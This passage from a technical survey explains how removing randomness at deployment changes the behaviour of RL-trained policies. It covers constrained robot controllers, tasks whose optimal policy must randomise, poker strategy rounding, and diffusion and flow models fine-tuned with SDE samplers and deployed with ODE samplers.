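J₀ is the expected return with its sign reversed, J_i is the i-th expected cost and b_i is its limit. The weight λ_i, which cannot be negative, sets how heavily exceeding that limit is penalised. C-PG alternates between changing θ to lower the expression and changing the weights to raise it, so the weight on a cost well above its limit keeps growing. The last term, with a small constant ω, stops the weights from growing indefinitely but lets the costs exceed their limits slightly. All the expectations are averages under noise, so in the hazard example the limit would be satisfied and C-PG would let the weight fall to zero.

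The earlier bound applies to each cost separately. Removing the noise can raise a cost by at most L√d·σ, where L is now the maximum rate at which the cost changes with the commands. A developer who knew L could lower the training limit by that amount, and the deployed controller would then meet the original limit. For a limit of 0.2 and one command with σ = 0.5, this works only if L is below 0.4, so the cost must take more than 2.5 units of command to rise from 0 to 1. The hazard cost doesn't meet this condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the hazard's edge.

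C-PG's full guarantee covers reward and limits together. Let e measure how far a controller is from solving the constrained problem. The expected excess over each limit is then at most 4e plus a term proportional to ω. Removing the noise changes e by at most

$$4\,(1+\Lambda_{\max})\,L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma, \qquad \Lambda_{\max}=\frac{U J_{\max}}{\omega},$$

where U is the number of limits and J_max the largest possible total cost. In their deployment experiments, Montenegro and colleagues set ω to 0.0001 and ran tasks of 100 steps. With one limit and a cost of at most 1 per step, as the theory assumes, Λ_max is a million. The guarantee is then far too loose to say whether the deployed controller keeps to its limit.

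Montenegro and colleagues suggest reducing ω and σ in proportion to the target error. The number of rollouts required then grows as between the sixth and eighth power of the inverse of that error. But Λ_max grows as ω shrinks, so the bound on the change in e stays roughly constant. The bound would vanish only if σ shrank faster than ω, and they already consider the low noise they suggest potentially impractical.

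In experiments, Montenegro and colleagues trained linear controllers on two simulated robots, CostSwimmer and CostHopper, with a cost for the energy of their commands. They trained for 3,000 updates at noise variances of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, then removed the noise. In their plots, the gap between the costs with and without noise grew with the variance. The gap in returns also grew when the noise was on the commands, but when it was on the weights, the gap grew only where the controller had learned to perform reasonably well. An intermediate noise level again gave the best noise-free return within the cost limit.

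In their other experiments, removing the noise mostly helped controllers stay within the limits. On CostLQR, a task with linear dynamics and a cost on commands, removing the command noise markedly lowered the cost and kept it consistently within the limit. On RobotWorld, where the agent controls velocity and acceleration, the noise-free controllers still exceeded the limit, but by less than the noisy ones. On a grid world with walls, costs and returns hardly changed.

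The shape of the cost function explains much of this. If a command a has cost a², noise adds exactly σ² to the average cost of every mean command, so removing the noise lowers the cost by that amount. RobotWorld's cost is quadratic, and energy costs generally rise with the size of the command. The cost of a narrow hazard instead peaks at its centre, where removing noise raises the cost, so good results on energy costs are no evidence about such hazards. Testers can find them by running the mean command without noise. In the example, the first noise-free step has a cost of 1, while the average in the training log is 0.16.

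## Tasks in which the best policy must randomise

Robot controllers usually perform better when action noise is turned off. In other tasks the best policy is random, and always taking its most probable action can make it perform very badly. This happens when an agent can't distinguish between situations that need different actions, and when an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

### A corridor with one reversed cell

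A standard textbook example has three cells in a row, with the goal just beyond the third. The agent starts in the first cell, can choose left or right, and loses 1 point per move. In the middle cell the actions are reversed, so choosing right moves the agent left. Choosing left in the first cell leaves it where it is. All three cells look the same to the agent and it has no memory, so its policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing right.

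Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the expected returns from the three cells. Each equals −1 for the next move plus the expected return from wherever that move leads:

$$v_1=-1+p\,v_2+(1-p)\,v_1,\qquad v_2=-1+p\,v_1+(1-p)\,v_3,\qquad v_3=-1+(1-p)\,v_2 .$$

The first equation gives v₁ = v₂ − 1/p. Putting this and the third equation into the second gives v₂ = −(3 − p)/(p(1 − p)), and so

$$v_1=-\frac{2(2-p)}{p(1-p)} .$$

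The best probability p of going right is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which gives a return of −11.66. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 must go right either 95% of the time, for a return of about −44, or 5% of the time, for a return of about −82. An agent that always goes right moves back and forth between the first two cells, and one that always goes left stays in the first cell, so neither reaches the goal.

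Right is the more probable action in the best policy, so greedy decoding always picks it. If the software stops an attempt after 1,000 moves, the return falls from −11.66 to −1,000. The bounds for smooth control problems do not limit the loss here, because the return drops without limit as p approaches 1.

Milder changes to the sampler do much less damage. The best policy makes right √2 times as probable as left, and sampling at a lower temperature T raises that ratio to the power 1/T.

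| Temperature | Probability of right | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.586 | −11.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | −12.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | −15.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | −70.1 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | never reaches the goal |

Even choosing each action with equal probability earns −12, so the exact probabilities hardly matter as long as both actions remain reasonably likely. A developer who saw almost no drop in return at temperature 0.5 could easily conclude wrongly that greedy decoding would be safe too.

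### Hidden state

If the agent could see which cell it was in, it would not need to randomise. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) starts from the known result that every finite, fully observed decision problem has a deterministic optimal policy. The value of a random choice in a state is an average of the values of the actions, so it can't exceed the largest of them. This argument fails when the state is hidden, because the agent cannot change its action in one state without also changing it in every state that looks the same.

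Their example has two states that look identical to the agent and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while B gives a reward of −R and leaves it in place. In the second state, A and B swap roles. The table gives returns for R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| Always the same action, from the better starting state | −8 |
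| A or B with equal probability | 0 |
| A and B in turn | at least 8 |
| Sees the state | 10 |

The differences grow in proportion to R, so the best randomised memoryless policy can be better than the best deterministic one by any amount. It can also be worse by any amount than the policy of an agent that sees the state.

Alternating A and B is deterministic but requires the agent to remember its last action. In the corridor, an agent that counts its moves can reach the goal in three by going right, left, right. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that randomisation can simulate memory to a certain extent. Developers can therefore give the agent a memory and retrain it instead of keeping the randomness.

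In the grid worlds, the values Q-learning learned did not depend on the exploration policy. Singh and colleagues show that they do depend on it when states look alike to the agent, because the exploration policy affects how often the agent is in each of those states. The learned values then describe a mixture of states that the deployed agent may encounter in different proportions.

An optimal policy can confine its randomness to a few situations. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, prove that there is always an optimal memoryless policy with limited randomness. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) adds that the agent never needs to randomise at an observation that only one state can produce.

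Even an agent that sees everything can face something very like hidden state after training. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to label pictures of clothing. Each wrong guess lost 1 point, and the agent kept guessing at the same picture until it was right or had used 20 guesses. The picture determines the label, so the best policy on the 10,000 training pictures is deterministic. But on a new picture, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses. The paper also tested two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that tried the labels in order of probability. Both did as well as the original agent in training and better on new pictures.

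The best memoryless policy in this task chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of the label's own probability. If one label has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, always guessing the first gives an average of 2 wrong guesses per picture, because all 20 guesses are wrong for one picture in ten. Under the square-root rule, the agent guesses the labels with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and averages about 0.6 wrong guesses. An agent that remembers its guesses averages 0.1.

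Adding the same noise in every state doesn't always work. Ghosh and colleagues construct problems where the best memoryless policy randomises in some states, but any policy that randomises substantially in every state does hardly any better than acting completely at random.

### Opponents who can learn the policy

In rock-paper-scissors, both players know all the past moves, but each must choose a move without knowing the other's current one. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, uses the game to show why reinforcement learning against an opponent may need random policies. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, playing each move a third of the time guarantees an average score of 0 against any opponent. If both players use this strategy, neither can gain by switching, so it is an equilibrium strategy.

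Now suppose a training run ends slightly off the optimum, with a policy that plays rock with probability 0.34 and paper and scissors with probability 0.33 each. An opponent who knows this can gain at most 0.01 per round on average, by always playing paper. If the deployed version always plays its most probable move, rock, the same opponent gains 1 per round.

A test against an equilibrium opponent would not detect this loss, which appears only when the opponent adapts. Rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 on average against an opponent who plays each a third of the time, so the measured deployment gap is zero.

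Littman measured the effect of an opponent's adaptation in a soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid, where a defender can block any predictable attack by standing in the right square. He trained two policies with Q-learning, which finds deterministic policies, and two with minimax-Q, a variant that finds the best randomised policy against a worst-case opponent. He then froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

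| Algorithm and training opponent | Random player | Hand-built player | Own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |

The policy with the best record against the two fixed opponents never won a game against its challenger. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even with their challengers, so their lower scores indicate that training had not converged. Because the policies came from different algorithms, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing randomness from a single policy.

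### When rounding helps in poker

Texas hold'em is too big to solve directly, so poker programs have commonly solved a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical, then played the resulting strategy in the real game. These strategies come from equilibrium solvers, not reinforcement learning, but a developer still has to decide whether the program should choose actions with exactly the computed probabilities.

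Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, tried two ways of rounding a strategy's action probabilities. Purification always plays the most probable action, choosing uniformly at random if several tie. Thresholding removes actions below a minimum probability and rescales the rest, much like truncated sampling from a language model.

They first generated 1.5 million random games in which each player has four options. They solved a version of each game with one option per player removed, then played that solution against the equilibrium of the full game. Purification raised the average payoff from −0.055 to −0.051. It helped in 17% of games, hurt in 11% and made no difference in the rest.

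The effect was much larger in Leduc hold'em, a version of poker with a six-card deck that is small enough to solve exactly. Purification improved 19 of 24 strategies against an equilibrium opponent. The smallest loss was 43.8 thousandths of a small bet per hand without purification and 1.9 with it. All five strategies that got worse involved the crudest simplification of the game, in which at least one player could not tell a jack from a king before the shared card appeared.

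At the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the team entered two no-limit hold'em programs with the same underlying strategy, one using purification and the other a threshold of 0.15. The purified program won its division, which ranked programs by total winnings. It also beat the thresholded program head to head and did better against five of their six other opponents.

Why would discarding a carefully calculated mixture help? Ganzfried and colleagues compare it to overfitting. The exact probabilities suit the simplified game, and small ones may be there only because the simplification is crude or the solver stopped early. One of their proofs uses a game that shows the mechanism. With one constant filled in, the row player's payoffs are:

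| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the simplified game leaves out Right, the solver plays Up a third of the time, which guarantees 2/3 against Left and Middle. In the full game the opponent plays Right, and this mixture earns −4. Purification, which means playing only Down here, earns −1 against Right, but it would earn 0 instead of 2/3 against an opponent who played Left. Ganzfried and colleagues note that in other games purification can do worse than the original mixture by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the opponent plays the full game's equilibrium strategy.

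Most of the competition programs played fixed strategies, so those results are weak evidence of how a program would do against an opponent who studies it. The team therefore calculated exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to its worst possible opponent relative to perfect play. The table gives the exploitability of two limit hold'em programs, the team's own GS6 and the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

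| Rounding | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 326 | 244 |
| Threshold 0.15 | 318 | 259 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 335 | 278 |
| Purification | 350 | 437 |

Rounding made GS6 harder to exploit, though full purification was not the best setting, but it made Hyperborean easier to exploit at every level. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that Hyperborean's strategy contained fewer errors for rounding to remove because it came from a finer simplification. Coarseness alone probably doesn't determine whether rounding helps, since the Leduc failures all involved the crudest simplification.

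Later programs applied rounding selectively. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes Claudico, a program that lost to four professionals. Claudico used higher rounding thresholds in later betting rounds, where the solver had converged less well, but it didn't round at all in the final betting round when it computed its strategy during play.

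Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, report a stronger effect in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Their program, Obscuro, beat the top-ranked human 16–4. It chooses from at most its three most probable moves, and randomises only when it calculates that doing so is safe. Over 1,000 games it scored 70.2% against a copy without these restrictions. Obscuro plays its solver's latest strategy, whose probabilities fluctuate, while the convergence proof covers only the average of the solver's strategies over time. However, both players in those 1,000 games were versions of the same program, and neither had trained to exploit the other.

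### Telling necessary randomness from leftover exploration

A trained policy may still randomise because the task requires it or because some exploration remains from training. The developer should keep the trained probabilities in the corridor, but remove the random moves in cliff walking, where they only push the agent off the edge.

One way to find out is to continue training without any fixed exploration rate or bonus for randomness. If one action is better, further training should make it more and more probable. In the corridor, p would instead settle near 0.59, where the return is highest. This test can miss randomness that the agent needs only in unfamiliar conditions. For example, the clothing agent would have become deterministic on its training pictures, where that was optimal.

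The developer should therefore also run the same weights with and without randomness on situations outside the training set, a test that the greedy corridor agent would fail on its first attempt. If there are opponents, the developer should train a challenger against each version, as in Littman's soccer game.

Within the same task, an agent may need to randomise where several states look alike to it and only lose reward by randomising elsewhere. Lowering a single global temperature reduces the useful randomness as well as the harmful, so the developer may have to set the sampler separately for different situations or give the agent enough memory to tell the states apart.

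## Image generators and robots trained with a random solver and run with a deterministic one

Turning off the noise in a Gaussian controller changes the commands it carries out, but an image generator can in theory produce the same mix of images with either a random or a deterministic sampler. The random sampler adds fresh noise at each step but also removes more of the old noise, and the two effects should cancel. A developer could then train with the random sampler and switch to the deterministic one for users. Reinforcement learning can upset this balance because it rewards only the finished image and leaves the steps before it unconstrained.

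### How two samplers can share one distribution

Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into an image in a series of small steps. To train a flow model, developers mix an image x₀ with noise ε,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon,$$

and teach a network v to predict the difference ε − x₀ from the mixture. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1 and works back to t = 0 in steps of size Δ:

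$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v(x_t,t).$$

This is a numerical solution of an ordinary differential equation (ODE). After the first draw of noise, nothing in it is random. A sampler based on a stochastic differential equation (SDE) draws fresh noise w at every step:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v(x_t,t) - \Delta\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\varepsilon + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;w .$$

Here ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in the mixture. The third term removes a little of the old noise beyond what the ODE step removes, and the last term replaces it with fresh noise.

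*Scores as Actions* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole family of such samplers. Each uses the score function, the gradient of the log density of noisy images, which points towards more probable images. In a flow model it equals −ε̂/t. A parameter η sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds. Setting η to 0 gives the ODE, and setting it to 1 adds as much noise as DDPM, an early diffusion sampler. If the network's score function is exact, every value of η gives the same distribution at every noise level.

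An "image" that is a single number shows why. Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model adds noise of standard deviation t, so the variance at noise level t is 1 + t². When the noise level falls by a small amount dt, the sampler's pull towards zero reduces the variance by 2(1 + η²)t dt, and the fresh noise adds back 2η²t dt. The net reduction is 2t dt for every η, which is how much 1 + t² falls.

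With an exact score function, the two samplers therefore produce images from the same distribution, so a rate of harmful images measured under one would hold under the other. They still produce different images from the same starting noise.

### Why training uses the random sampler

Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* that developers usually train with an SDE sampler because it explores, then deploy an ODE sampler because it is consistent and efficient.

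DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), one of the standard training algorithms, treats generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the current noisy image and the step number, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. Only the last step earns a reward, which usually comes from a model trained to predict which images people prefer. DDPO then makes the steps that led to a high-reward image more probable, which requires calculating how probable each step was.

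An SDE step has a simple probability. It is a Gaussian draw with mean μ, which the network determines, and standard deviation σ. Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to flow models, compares the probability of a step x′ under the new and old weights. As Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, write it, the logarithm of their ratio is

$$\log r = \frac{\lVert x'-\mu_{\text{old}}\rVert^2-\lVert x'-\mu_{\text{new}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

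Raising this ratio for a successful attempt moves the mean towards the point that the random step reached. In an ODE step, σ is 0, so the expression is undefined. Similarly, a language model's update has nothing to adjust under greedy decoding.

Training uses an SDE because the ODE sampler does not provide a usable probability for each step. Variety alone would not require an SDE, since the ODE sampler already produces different images from different starting noise, and those images can receive different rewards.

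### How fine-tuning breaks the match

Sheng and colleagues analyse fine-tuning that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(Y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Y\,\Vert\,Y_{\text{base}}),$$

where Y is the finished image, r its reward, and the KL term a penalty for moving the distribution of finished images away from the base model's. If the network is flexible enough, the best final distribution is the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. The objective doesn't say how the sampler should get there, and many different sequences of intermediate distributions end at the same place.

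The match between samplers depends on those intermediate distributions. Let p be the density of the noisy images at some step, s the network's score function and g the scale of the noise. Changing η changes how p evolves by

$$\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^2\,\big(\Delta p-\nabla\!\cdot(p\,s)\big),$$

where Δp is the Laplacian of p. If s is the true gradient of log p, then p·s equals the gradient of p, the two terms cancel and η has no effect. After fine-tuning, s need not be that gradient. The extra pull and the fresh noise may then no longer balance, and the finished images can depend on η.

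The one-number model makes the failure concrete. Sheng and colleagues call it variance-exploding because its variance grows with the noise level. The base model pulls every sample towards 0. Fine-tuning may change only the point c towards which the sampler pulls, and the reward is −(x − 1)². Sampling starts from noise with mean 0 at noise level T, and by the end the mean has covered this fraction of the distance to c:

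$$1-(1+T^2)^{-(1+\eta^2)/2}.$$

For T = 10, the SDE sampler with η = 1 moves the mean 1 − 1/101, or 99.0%, of the way from 0 to c. The ODE sampler pulls the mean toward c half as strongly and moves it 1 − 1/√101, or 90.0%, of the way. With no penalty, training sets c to 1.01 so that the SDE mean is exactly 1. The ODE mean then reaches only 0.91. The learned score function would be exact if the noisy samples were centred on 1.01 throughout, but they start centred on 0.

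The shortfall depends on the noise level η used in training. It is about 1% for η = 0.2 and 5% for η = 0.5, and it stays below 10% for any η. A penalty β lowers the target mean to 1/(1 + β/2), but the ODE still falls 9% short of that target when η = 1.

| Penalty β | SDE mean | ODE mean | SDE reward | ODE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | −1.000 | −0.998 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −1.250 | −1.287 |

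With no penalty, the ODE sampler gets a slightly higher reward despite missing the target, because the reward is nearly flat around its peak and the ODE samples are a little less spread out. With β = 2, the trained mean is on the slope of the reward, where the same relative error lowers the reward more.

### What the bounds guarantee

For this variance-exploding model, Sheng and colleagues prove that the two rewards differ by at most about 1/(2T), or 0.05 at T = 10. The larger gap in the table, 0.037, is within that limit. A larger T lowers the limit because both samplers run for longer, so their results depend less on where they started.

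The paper also analyses a variance-preserving model, which shrinks the signal as it adds noise so that the total variance stays at 1. The theorem as printed limits the gap to about e^(−T²)/2, but the proof gives e^(−T²/2)/2. For T = 2, η = 1 and β = 2, the formulas in the proof give a gap of 0.063, which is below the proof's limit of 0.068 but about seven times the printed limit of 0.009. Both results extend to mixtures of Gaussians in many dimensions, provided the centres of the mixture have no component in the direction the reward pulls.

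The variance-exploding theorem also gives a lower bound of about 1 − 1/(2T), or 0.95 at T = 10, on how much fine-tuning raises the ODE reward. The bound holds without a penalty but fails for β = 2, where the reward rises by only 0.71, from −2.00 to −1.287. The proof omits the reward lost when the penalty stops the model's mean halfway to the target.

For general networks, the paper runs both samplers from the same starting noise and limits how fast their paths can separate. With the time horizon T set to 1, the result is

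$$|\text{gap}| \le L_r\,C\,\max(\eta,\eta^2)\,\sqrt{1+A}.$$

L_r limits how steeply the reward changes with the image, and A limits the mean squared length of the network's score function. C depends on the noise schedule and on how sharply the score function can change between nearby images. The bound correctly shrinks to zero with η, since an SDE with η = 0 is the ODE. Sheng and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous, but C grows exponentially with the sharpness of the score function, and for standard normal data A equals the number of dimensions, so for a large image model the bound may be no more informative than those for Gaussian action noise. If the network always pulls nearby samples together strongly enough, a separate bound grows only in proportion to η.

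The fine-tuned parameters are optimal for the SDE objective, which guarantees an improvement only for the SDE sampler. The ODE sampler is certain to improve only if the SDE sampler's improvement exceeds the gap between the two samplers' rewards. Optimality therefore doesn't establish, as Sheng and colleagues state it does, that the ODE reward can never fall below the base model's.

A developer can't infer an improvement in the deployed sampler from an improvement in training, as a different, contrived reward in the same one-number model shows. Suppose samples within 3 of 100 get a reward of 1, samples within 3 of 91 get −1, and all others get 0. The base model's samples lie around 0, so their reward is 0. Training without a penalty moves the SDE mean to 100, where almost every sample gets 1. The ODE mean falls 9% short, at 91, where almost every sample gets −1.

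### Gaps measured in image generators

In practice, the ODE sampler did improve. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, with DDPO for 200 updates, then generated images with both samplers. The table shows the runs trained on ImageReward, a model of human preferences. The base model scored 0.32.

| η in training | ODE | SDE | SDE minus ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
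| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The difference grew roughly in proportion to η, but the run with the smallest difference did not give the best deployed model. Training at η = 1.2 produced better ODE images than training at 1.0, so choosing η to minimise the difference would have been a mistake here, as it was for the simulated robots.

Fine-tuning narrowed the deployment gap at η = 1.2 from −0.16 to −0.11. On animal prompts, the base model scored 0.38 with the ODE sampler and 0.54 with the SDE sampler. These scores would have been equal with an exact score function and infinitely small steps, so the initial gap must come from errors in the network or from the finite number of steps. During training, the ODE score rose by 0.54 and the SDE score by 0.49. Measured this way, all of the learned preference carried over to the deployed sampler.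 A broader set of prompts gave a similar result, with final scores of 1.09 and 1.17.

In a longer run, the model was trained on PickScore, another preference model, at η = 1.2 until the reward collapsed. The table gives the SDE score minus the ODE score on both preference models.

| Update | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.115 |
| 200 | 0.119 | 0.146 |
| 400 | 0.102 | 0.167 |
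| 600 | 0.028 | 0.118 |
| 800 | 0.057 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| 1,200 | 0.006 | 0.129 |
| 1,400 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| 1,476 (collapse) | 0.564 | 0.907 |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the gap narrows as image quality improves. The results on ImageReward, which this run did not optimise, fit that conclusion. On PickScore, which it did optimise, the gap fluctuated with no clear trend until late in the run. The gap was also not negligible. In a 200-update run at the same η, training raised the ODE sampler's PickScore by 0.48, from 20.69 to 21.17, and the SDE sampler scored 0.16 higher than that.

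The last row matters most for testing because the ODE sampler was doing far worse than the SDE sampler at update 1,476, though the two had nearly agreed at update 1,400. Testing only at update 1,400 would not have revealed this gap. A developer who followed only the SDE reward would have underestimated how badly the deployed images had deteriorated.

The gap can be positive or negative. Sheng and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1, a newer flow model, with MixGRPO, which uses random steps within a sliding window and ODE steps elsewhere. The gap again shrank towards zero. With η = 1.2, pure ODE sampling consistently scored higher on ImageReward than the mixture used in training.

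### More accurate random steps

Part of the mismatch comes from taking too few steps. Training needs many images, so developers often generate each one in 6 to 30 steps. *PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with so few steps, the usual SDE step, which Flow-GRPO also uses, leaves too much noise in the image. Each step calculates its correction once, at the start, and ignores the effect of the noise it then adds.

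The error is easy to calculate if the data consist of a single image. Going from noise level t to t′ = t − Δ should leave noise of size t′, but the usual step leaves

$$\sqrt{\Big(t'-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta}{2t}\Big)^2+\sigma_t^2\Delta}.$$

With ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting of 0.7, the step from noise level 0.2 to 0.1 leaves noise of size 0.131, 31% more than the intended 0.1.

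PRECISE instead assumes that the network's estimate of the clean image, x̂₀, stays fixed during a step. The equation then has an exact solution:

$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+t'\rho\,\hat\varepsilon+t'\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;w,\qquad \rho=\Big(\frac{t'(1-t)}{t(1-t')}\Big)^{\eta^2/2}.$$

The old and fresh noise now add up to size t′ whatever η is. Zou and colleagues compared single steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reference that divided each step into 400 smaller ones. The average error was 0.048 for PRECISE and 0.485 for the usual step. PRECISE also beat an earlier fix, CPS, which has the right amount of noise but loses some of the variety in the images.

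After 3,000 training iterations with ten-step generation, PRECISE reached a PickScore of 23.75, compared with 23.67 for CPS and 23.24 for Flow-GRPO. Zou and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Accurate steps make training more effective, but it is unclear how much they narrow the deployment gap, because the paper ranks the methods by final reward and does not give separate ODE and SDE scores.

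Even a perfect SDE solver would leave the 9% shortfall in the one-number model, because that figure is calculated for infinitely small steps. The shortfall comes from the learned score function, and removing it requires training differently.

### Training on images from the deterministic sampler

He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, generate the training images with the ODE sampler itself. They take one starting noise ε* and make a group of similar ones,

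$$\varepsilon_i=\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\;\varepsilon^*+\delta\,z_i,$$

where each z_i is fresh noise and δ sets how far apart the group members are. The weights in the formula keep each starting noise standard normal, so every image in the group is one that the ODE sampler could have produced for a user.

That leaves the problem of step probabilities. He and colleagues choose one member of the group as an anchor and invent a policy under which generation could jump from the anchor's path to that of a neighbour:

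$$\pi(i)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert x_k-x_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2)}.$$

The jumps never happen, and the formula only supplies probabilities that GRPO raises or lowers. This moves the anchor towards neighbours with high rewards and away from those with low rewards. The rewards therefore come from the deployed sampler, but the update still uses a substitute policy.

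He et al. compared Neighbor GRPO with MixGRPO on FLUX.1-dev. When both generated training images in 25 steps with the same kind of solver, Neighbor GRPO scored slightly lower on all three rewards used in training (1.571 against 1.604 on ImageReward, for example) and slightly higher on three others. Matching the training sampler to the deployed one made little visible difference to quality.

The larger advantage was speed, because ODE sampling allows more sophisticated solvers that need fewer steps. With eight steps and fewer anchors per update, an iteration took 45 seconds instead of 238, and the ImageReward score rose to 1.640. In a study, 46 people preferred the method's images to those of two SDE-based baselines in 72% and 61% of comparisons. The fast version changed several things at once, so these results do not isolate the benefit of training on the deployed sampler.

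A further group of methods avoids step probabilities altogether. Ping, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Factory*, a software framework for comparing training algorithms, describe two of them, DiffusionNFT and advantage weighted matching (AWM). Both take a finished image, add noise to it again and train the network to predict the velocity, as in the original training. The reward determines how strongly each image counts. AWM, for instance, minimises

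$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(x_0)\,\lVert v(x_t,t)-(\varepsilon-x_0)\rVert^2\big],$$

where A(x₀) is the image's advantage, based on its reward. DiffusionNFT contrasts a version of the network that favours high-reward images with one that favours low-reward images. Neither method uses the path by which the sampler reached the image, so developers can generate training images with any solver, including the one they will deploy.

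These methods also fit the network to noisy versions of the finished images at every noise level, whereas reward-only fine-tuning does nothing to keep the score function matched to the intermediate distributions. If all the weights were positive, the best network would be an exact flow model of the reweighted images, and its SDE and ODE samplers would again produce the same distribution of images. This argument holds only approximately for AWM, which gives below-average images negative weights, and for DiffusionNFT, which contrasts high-reward images with low-reward ones.

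Zou and colleagues tested DiffusionNFT at 30 generation steps, where it scored 23.35 on PickScore, against 23.42 for PRECISE. It was ahead on some measures and behind on others. It became unstable when trained with ten-step generation. On this evidence, developers can match the training and deployment samplers without losing much image quality, but nobody has yet shown that doing so produces clearly better images.

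### Robots that generate their actions

Some robot controllers generate motor commands the way flow models generate images. A vision-language-action model of this kind receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in words, then refines random noise into a short sequence of commands. An ODE sampler makes this refinement deterministic, but each sequence still starts from new random noise.

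In *π_RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune two such models, π0 and π0.5, with reinforcement learning. They note that the probability of an ODE-generated action is hard to compute accurately with few refinement steps, and that deterministic refinement prevents exploration. They offer two remedies.

Flow-SDE converts the ODE into an SDE, as Flow-GRPO does, including the term that compensates for the fresh noise. Flow-Noise takes the ordinary ODE step and adds Gaussian noise. A small network, trained along with the policy, sets the size of that noise. After training, the developers discard this network and keep the deterministic sampler. Flow-Noise has no compensating term, so removing its noise would change the distribution of commands even if the flow were exact. Removing ordinary action noise from a controller has the same effect.

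The table gives success rates in percent on four sets of simulated manipulation tasks, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and tasks | Demonstrations only | Flow-SDE | Flow-Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 57.6 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| π0, ManiSkill | 38.4 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| π0, MetaWorld | 50.8 | 78.1 | 85.8 |
| π0, CALVIN | 57.5 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| π0.5, average of all four | 55.6 | 86.6 | 84.7 |

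The policy evidently kept what it had learned after the noise network was discarded. The compensating term gave Flow-SDE no consistent advantage, perhaps because a policy trained with uncompensated noise learns to adjust for the noise.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gap for π0 with Flow-SDE, on one group of LIBERO tasks. They compared success rates with the training noise on and off, before reinforcement learning and after 100 updates.

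| Noise level | Before, noise on | Before, noise off | After, noise on | After, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.3 | 65.2 | 59.5 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 46.6 | 65.2 | 95.3 | 98.1 |

At a noise level of 0.2, the training policy got worse by 2.8 percentage points while the deployed policy improved by 7.9. A developer who followed only the training curve would have concluded that the updates were making the policy worse. At a noise level of 0.8, training shrank the gap between the two policies from 18.6 points to 2.8, which suggests that the policy learned to succeed despite the noise.

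Low noise therefore gave a smaller gap before training, but a larger gap and much worse robot performance afterwards. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unstable updates with very large gradients. The formula for the log-ratio is consistent with this explanation, since it divides by 2σ², so low noise magnifies small differences.

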